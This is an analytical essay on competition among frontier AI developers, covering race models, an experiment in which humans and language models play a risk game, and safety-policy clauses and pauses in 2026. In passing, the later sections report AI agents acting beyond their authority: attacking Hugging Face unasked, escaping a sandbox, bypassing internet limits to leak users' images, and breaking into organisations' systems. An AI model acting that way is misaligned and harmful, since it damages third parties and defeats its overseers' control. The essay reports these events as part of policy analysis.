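*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast competitors go rather than when they stop. In the model, three AI companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability, but it also means running dangerous systems for more months.

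Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan treats these figures as a scenario, not as estimates.

The model measures how much safer an extra month must make the race before a company will accept the delay. At racing speed, the month must reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rates added together) by 8.3 percentage points. Gan divides this figure into three parts:

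- 0.25 points for discounting, because money is worth slightly less if it arrives a month later
- 0.5 points for harm to others, because each company counts only a third of the danger that it adds
- 7.5 points for the contest, because a month's head start improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's value.

A rule that delayed all three companies equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged, and together they would count the danger to all three. They would accept an extra month of delay if it reduced the hazard by as little as 0.25 points. "Others" means only the other two companies, so these figures all leave out the harm to everyone else.

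The 7.5 points come from Gan's assumption that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and don't measure how much real companies care about winning. Gan makes the contest strong enough to produce that level of spending. Discounting and harm to others account for 0.75 points, so the contest has to account for the rest.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
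|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each company counts a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If the companies start counting all the danger before the contest is removed, removing it accounts for only 39 per cent of that reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize.

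The average over both orders is 65 per cent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent when that chance is 25 per cent. The contest is therefore important in both scenarios, but it is the main cause only in the more dangerous one.

In this model, as in the earlier example of two firms sharing a market, rivals' risks add up, so a company that stops alone reduces the danger. If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Most of that improvement comes from the company's own restraint. Because Gan assumes that each company creates a third of the danger, the chance would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if the rivals had not slowed.

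In Gan's model, companies race harder when they have more competitors. When there are two companies, they use 11 per cent of their computing power for capability research. With three the share is 50 per cent, and with four it is 95 per cent, the most the model allows. These figures assume that each newcomer brings its own computing power but that the total danger at a given research level stays the same. If each newcomer also adds danger, individual companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

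In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn consider an industry with a fixed pool of resources. According to Gan, they find that when the pool is divided among more firms, more of it goes towards speed. This agrees with the 2016 model, in which adding teams can raise the danger even if no team's skill changes.

If every company published its advances immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. Any delay in publishing would restore some of the competition. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the discoveries. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026 and concludes that the accord would not slow the race.

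### A race between volunteers

People don't always do what a model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which volunteers recruited online played companies in a race. They played in pairs, and 340 of them finished. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them equally.

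Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round, whatever the other player did. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's choices that had been Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if all of them had been. The table shows what each player could expect from a race of average length (nine rounds) and how often players chose Unsafe after the first round.

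| Maximum risk | Points each if both always play Safe | Points each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the players had no reason to want both sides to stop, so the game was close to what Oye calls Deadlock. At 60 and 90 per cent, both would have done much better by always playing Safe. But a player whose rival always played Safe could win by choosing Unsafe just once, and could expect about 99 points from doing so even at 90 per cent, so it is not surprising that many people took risks.

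Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the groups facing 60 and 90 per cent risk, and found almost no difference between them. Players in a 10 per cent group, which was added later, chose Unsafe more often than players in the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation, so the level of risk had some effect. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they played the race.

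The other player's last move was the best predictor of what people did next. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.3 times as high if the other player had just chosen it. This is consistent with people taking risks because their rivals do, but it doesn't prove it, since each move also depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe did not become more cautious when they were ahead, and if anything took more risks. The analyses of position and of the rival's last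 move were both exploratory, so the researchers had not planned them in advance.

The game also differs from the AI models in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players had no reason to fear a reckless rival except as a competitor for the prize. The experiment can therefore show whether people match a rival's risks, but not whether they would stop to avoid a disaster that would ruin both players.

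### Language models in the same game

Later in 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for human players. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human share, at 54 per cent, but its choices depended much less on its rival's last move than the humans' did.

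The models also differed in what most influenced their choices. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, as it did for people. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap between the players, while two Gemini models' choices depended most on the level of risk.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, which gives a pair of players the best payoff in each case. But the model was playing a copy of itself, which may make that outcome easier to reach than it would be with a stranger, so the result doesn't show that the model would hold back against a different rival.

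In games with three to five players, risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. These trials were small, and adding players also changed the payoffs, so they are weak evidence against the models in which more competitors increase the danger.

Instructions had a much larger effect. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used such a model to make decisions could therefore change its behaviour in a race by editing a sentence or two of the model's instructions.

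It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent.

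## Why do AI developers say they cannot stop alone, and does the argument hold?

The people who run AI companies have explained publicly why they keep developing AI despite the risks, and much of what they say resembles Prince's account of the buyout loans.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause to let regulators and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He said "I think so" and added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most mental work. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange. He had already said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of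 AI progress* that slower development "may be a good thing".

Amodei also said he would prefer a joint slowdown. In a session with Hassabis recorded by the World Economic Forum, he described China as the main obstacle. He said that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

Amodei sounded less hopeful a few days later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. If one company did not build powerful AI, Amodei wrote, others would do so "nearly as fast". He also called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", in a passage Quartz highlighted. Money on that scale would tempt a company even without rivals.

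In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's control, and that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Shantanu Jain wrote that companies and countries had an interest in advancing AI as fast as possible even if humanity did not, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

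The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. That made the letter easier to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but still preferred having a plan to panicking. Most signatories could not have slowed their company down, but one of them, Amodei, could have.

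On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about safety. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

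Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Anthropic committed to only one of the essay's three steps, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. The other two steps, which would limit speed, required agreement between companies and then between governments. Like most of the states that held back alone, Anthropic went first on a step that put little at risk. Outside evaluators cost a company some money and reduce its secrecy, while a speed limit could make it fall behind its rivals.

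### Clauses about competitors

The companies have also written this reasoning into their safety policies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Under an exception in a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

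OpenAI adopted a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It reasoned that a rival's careless release raises the danger everyone already faces, so OpenAI's own safeguards can remove less of that danger.

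The argument makes sense for some dangers. If a rival's model will explain how to make a pathogen, a criminal turned away by OpenAI can use that model instead. The argument makes much less sense for a system that escapes its developer's control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chance that other companies' agents might do the same didn't make anyone safer. A second uncontrollable system adds its own chance of disaster, as in the version of the two-firm example where the firms' risks are independent.

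In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its policy commits it to delaying development if it both has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A month earlier, Amodei had been confident that he and Hassabis could work things out.

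A company that is six months ahead can slow down by six months without being overtaken, so a lead is a sensible condition for slowing down. However, Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The condition is also least likely to be met when competition is fiercest, because no company has a significant lead in a close race, and that is when developers are most tempted to skimp on safety. In Anthropic's defence, outsiders were taking false comfort from a promise that it would have broken under pressure.

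### The chatbots that stayed in the lab

Both Google and Anthropic had held a product back before. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021 but did not release it to the public. Two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a release, but according to the Wall Street Journal, managers told them the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left that year and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

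Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it chose to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users within about two months. Google's managers declared a "code red". According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if its chatbot made things up. In February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. That month Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and put its technology into a search engine, said of Google to The Verge: "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google opened Bard to the public in March. Employees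 who tested it had called it a liar, and one had asked managers not to launch it, according to Bloomberg.

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had become smaller.

The episode supports the claim that others will go ahead. Google and Anthropic held back, but the public had a chatbot within months. The episode also shows that a company can speed up a rival without releasing anything. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT after its leaders heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

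Anthropic's and Google's decisions to delay releasing their models are weaker evidence that holding back ruins a company. Anthropic gave OpenAI a head start of more than three months with the public. Yet Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026, citing two consecutive profitable quarters and preparations to sell shares to the public. Google also caught up. Both companies had kept developing models and delayed only their release. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answered questions directly might have hurt its search advertising.

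### Would a careful firm make things worse by stopping?

Anthropic makes a stronger argument than that stopping would change nothing. It says that less careful rivals would carry on, and that a careful company that stays at the frontier can do safety research and influence other companies and governments. If all of this is true, stopping alone would make the world more dangerous.

Rivals would almost certainly carry on if a leading company stopped, so the argument depends on how much they would slow down. Rivals learn what is possible from a leading company's results, and its sales encourage investors to fund more development. They would lose that help if it stopped, though they could hire its staff and rent its computers. Amodei's phrase "nearly as fast" implies some delay, and by his own account time has become valuable. Suppose an extra year would cut the chance of catastrophe by six percentage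 points, with each month contributing equally. If a company's withdrawal delayed everyone by a month, it would lower the chance by half a point. That reduction matters, though the loss of the company's safety work could outweigh it.

There is little evidence that rivals are less careful. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades for seven companies' plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces these grades.

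| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | D− | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | F | 0.67 |
| Meta | F | 0.33 |
| xAI | F | 0.23 |
| Zhipu AI | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 |

Anthropic came first, which supports the direction of its claim. But its D suggests that its plans were also poor, and it scored only slightly higher than Google DeepMind. The grades are more than a year old and measure plans and research better than results. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had also had incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though less severe.

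Founders also tend to believe that their own company will be the careful one. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic to put more weight on safety, and in 2023 Musk started xAI, which he also presented as a safer alternative. At most one of these companies can be the most careful, but each had a reason to enter the race, and each gave the others another rival to cite as a reason for not stopping.

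Whether a careful newcomer makes disaster less likely overall depends on how much the extra competition raises the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 30 per cent if an existing company builds very powerful AI first and 20 per cent if the newcomer does. If the newcomer has a 40 per cent chance of being first, its entry lowers the overall chance from 30 to 26 per cent. But if the competition also leaves everyone less time for safety and raises both chances by five points, the overall chance is 31 per cent, and the newcomer should have stayed out. If the newcomer were only five points safer than the others instead of ten, two points of extra danger would cancel the benefit.

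In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful company's practices to compete for staff and customers. He thinks this works best if the careful company leads, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He argues that this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

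Rivals sometimes copy good practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first policy. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practices after a few recruits have done so, though outsiders cannot easily check this. Bad practices can spread the same way, and by early 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had policies that let them do less on safety if their rivals did less.

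The case for staying at the frontier to do safety research has become stronger. Researchers can learn things from today's models that they could not have learned from 2023 models, and a company that stops building new models will eventually be studying old ones. But people who don't build frontier models can study them too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack without having built any of the agents. Outsiders depend on the companies for access, though, which is a good reason to want the embedded evaluators that Amodei has promised.

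Anthropic has had some influence on the rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists laws the company supported in California, New York and Illinois. They mostly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He thinks such laws are no longer enough and recent government action is at least a year behind the technology. The White House also encouraged something like his embedded evaluators within weeks of his September essay. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened if Anthropic had been a research institute with no product to sell, but politicians probably listen more closely to a company that could lose money under the rules it recommends.

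### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general form of this defence in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, troubled by their consciences, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover thought this absurd, and held that someone who causes part of a harm is responsible for that part, even if it is too small for anyone to notice.

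That answers one excuse open to an AI researcher or small company whose own contribution to the danger seems negligible. It doesn't answer the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. If another bandit will take whatever the first one leaves, the first saves no beans by staying home. A person in that position can still object to being the one who does it, and Glover also considered how one person's refusal may affect other people. That effect could be large among frontier AI companies, because there are only a handful and they watch one another closely. Rivals may also not fully replace a company that stops. Even when CVS gave up cigarettes, other shops probably did not pick up all of its sales.

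Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned whether there was a race of the usual kind. In her December 2022 essay "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI", she pointed out that a prisoner's dilemma requires a prize worth winning. If powerful AI would probably kill everyone regardless of who built it, a developer who understood this would have no reason to race. If a careful developer might build it safely, whether it should race would depend on how much safer it was than its rivals and how much time racing would take away from safety work. She also listed technologies that people had left alone or held back despite their apparent value, including human cloning.

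Cloning was never likely to earn anyone trillions of dollars, so it may have been easier to give up. The developers also do not believe that AI will probably kill everyone. Amodei wrote in November that with the right choices the risks could be made "very small". To someone who believes that, the race has a prize, and it is better for a more careful developer to win it. Grace and the developers therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous the technology is, and that determines whether they think the race is worth winning.

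But if Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said at Davos, they were in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma, and a company that visibly stopped could lead others to stop too. It would need a way to show that it had stopped, since outsiders can't see what a company is training. Amodei says his embedded evaluators are meant to make promises about speed verifiable. A company that only wanted an excuse to continue would have less reason to offer verification.

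### Telling a constraint from an excuse

Several critics think the developers want protection from competition. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits on their speed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the proposal as a way to raise rivals' costs, in which Anthropic voluntarily accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the burden would be hardest on young companies.

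Prince had the same legal problem, and his request to the regulators was open to the same suspicion. Antitrust law does hinder a joint slowdown, but it does not stop a company from slowing down alone. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made that point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

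His test is too simple. A company that truly could not stop alone would fail it, and so would one that was only pretending. A company could also benefit from a rule that is good for everyone else. Support for a rule is most convincing when it comes from a company that the rule would hurt, and a limit on everyone's speed does little harm to the company in front. Churchill's naval holidays would likewise have preserved Britain's lead. Altman's and Musk's support is more convincing if, as Karpf believes, Anthropic was ahead of them. Anthropic's support would be more convincing if it backed a rule that let its rivals catch up.

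Outsiders should learn even more from how a company behaves when it has a lead. If rivals are the constraint, the company should slow down as its lead grows and speed up as the lead shrinks, much as Churchill adjusted his building plans to Germany's. If it is after money, it will use the lead to win more customers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. To check that, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic delayed, for how long, and what its managers expected the delay to cost. Prince never gave such figures for the buyout loans.

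Decisions that rivals do not directly force are another clue to whether the argument holds. Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei could answer that Anthropic needs the money to keep up, but a company could say this about almost anything that makes it richer. The answer would be more persuasive if Anthropic also said how much money would be enough.

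The evidence hardest to reconcile with this argument is in Amodei's November essay, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Rivals can make a pause infeasible. He considers it undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but also because he expects AI to bring great benefits and believes companies can build it safely. Those last two reasons would remain even if every competitor stopped. He has consistently said he would prefer to go more slowly if others did, so rivalry may well explain Anthropic's speed, but it can't be the whole explanation for why Anthropic is building the technology.

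Part of this argument became easier to test from August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work while their competitors could continue.

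## What happened when AI developers paused in 2026?

In July 2026 Leo Gao of OpenAI said that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. In August OpenAI stopped part of its training while its rivals were free to continue. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training and withheld at least one finished model from the public, without any agreement requiring them to.

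Neither company stopped developing AI, and each of the year's pauses halted only one or two stages of the process. A developer starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, to make it better at work such as coding. After testing the model, the developer sells access to it and uses it to help build the next one.

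| When (2026) | What stopped | What went on | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic's general release of Mythos | Sales of other Claude models | Fear of misuse | About four months |
| Summer | Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Other training | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks |
| August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Sales of existing models | A model's escape from its test environment | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
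| September | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of existing models | An agent's way around its internet limits | No known end date |
| October | OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | The model's failure to stay within its instructions in tests | Indefinite |
| November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Smaller research and two new releases | No incident, but higher standards | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
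| From 30 November | Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | Sales of models already released | Need to detect misuse better | No end date |
| From 30 November | Anthropic's use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | Safety and security research with the same model | Fear of runaway self-improvement | 14 days per model |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported OpenAI's August pause. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and the company was moving resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reported that OpenAI was also slowing the release of new models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

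The September pause was broader. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Webtekno, describes an agent that used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. The article also mentions unauthorised access to government websites and says it is unclear whether the pause has ended. The pause may therefore have lasted a few weeks or more than two months.

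The account of OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes from unnamed sources. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Anthropic described its own summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

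The November delay is the only training pause in the table that was not triggered by an incident. Anthropic had raised the security and alignment standard it required before training its next generation of models, and did not yet meet it. On 30 November, Amodei presented the delay as one of several first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

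### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI answered the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", but gave no figure. Prince gave no figure either when he explained why Citigroup could not leave the buyout market.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In October he wrote on X that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger's sceptical account of Anthropic's pauses, quotes that remark. The lost lead could be one month or three, and the estimate comes from Amodei, who made the decision to hold the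 model back.

It is too early for the November delay to show up in Anthropic's market share. Customers buy finished models, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic kept supplying them. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A model that starts pretraining in January instead of November will reach customers late, but they won't notice until well into 2027. OpenAI probably lost sales sooner because it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it was nearly finished, though it could still offer GPT-6 Astra.

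Investors reacted faster than customers, but it is unclear whether they were rewarding restraint. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning that Amodei's essay put the delay in the headlines, according to the blogger.

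There are other explanations. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to them at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy the indexes had to buy. Investors who bought shares in the offering could also have known about the delay beforehand, because Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October said that the company had "recently" put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

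The essay also contained better news for shareholders. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had sped up the work. The Japanese news site Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Some buyers of Anthropic's shares may have thought it could take customers from these companies.

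The offering is better evidence than the rise on 30 November, because investors put a record sum into a company that had just told them it was delaying its next model. They might have paid more without the delay, but it clearly did not deter them.

### Did rivals follow, or take advantage?

Google did not slow its releases. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the date of Gemini 4 Neon's release, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a weak source because it republishes other outlets' stories, and here it repeats Google's claim that Neon ranks first on a coding agent index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. If the claim is true and the index included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Neon was ahead of Opus 5.5 at writing software. Opus 5.5 had led the same firm's broader intelligence index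 in late September, and first place in coding doesn't show that Google had overtaken Anthropic in general.

Google can't have built Neon in response to Anthropic's delay. Anthropic put off a training run due to start in November, and Neon was on sale that month, so Google must have pretrained it well before then. OpenAI's shelved release may have helped Google more, since GPT-6.1 Astra would have been competing for customers in October, just as the new Gemini models began to arrive. But Google would have gained from that without changing its plans.

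Hassabis had said in January that he would favour a pause if every other big developer joined, and he endorsed Amodei's September essay. Google's releases are consistent with his position, because the others had not all paused. They suggest that partial pauses by two of the three companies are not enough to get the third to join. Google may have slowed some internal work, which outsiders could not see.

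OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to matching each other in the summer, when both cut back reinforcement learning. But each had just had its own security incidents, which gave it a reason to cut back regardless of what the other did. They then diverged, with Anthropic releasing Opus 5.5 in the same month that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. In October, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the company's delay. OpenAI had five weeks to respond before it published its essay, which announces no new pause.

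On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published years of internal figures on how well its models predict text, a measure called perplexity, and proposed using it to set common limits. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The disclosure was a real concession, but it may not calm a race. In the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know one another's capabilities can give up more safety than teams that don't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms instead need to know whether a rival has stopped.

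Neither company could easily learn that about the other. Altman and Brockman complain in their essay that OpenAI makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. The blogger makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day in January when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its own safeguards are good enough.

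Embedded evaluators could check the dates, and METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. But thezvi writes that developers promised evaluators the same full access as employees and have not given it, partly to protect trade secrets. The blogger also points out that Anthropic has not said who will check the 14-day wait, or whether anyone will publish a record of what the new model worked on.

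Even a rival that could see everything had little reason to copy Anthropic. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop together because each knows the other has stopped for good. But Anthropic named the month it expected to start again, so a competitor could carry on until then.

### Did smaller research make up the lost time?

Amodei acknowledges in a note to his November essay that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay. UA.News summarises him as saying that this offsets some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

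The only published estimate suggests that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. It comes from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), in which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the project's own model. Lifland, whose worked example supplied the main inputs to Gan's model, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

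Pretraining is only one source of progress. Anthropic can spend the wait looking for better training methods, improving its existing models and planning a more efficient run that uses what its researchers learn in the meantime. Lifland's estimate implies that the six-week wait delays dangerous capabilities by about 5 per cent of that time, or roughly two days.

This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the delay was very substantial. If other research makes up most of the lost progress, Anthropic has given up little of its lead. If Anthropic has given up much of its lead, the delay has probably improved safety more than Lifland calculates. Amodei has a reason to stress the sacrifice, while Lifland wants a full pause as soon as possible and so has a reason to stress how little the delay achieves.

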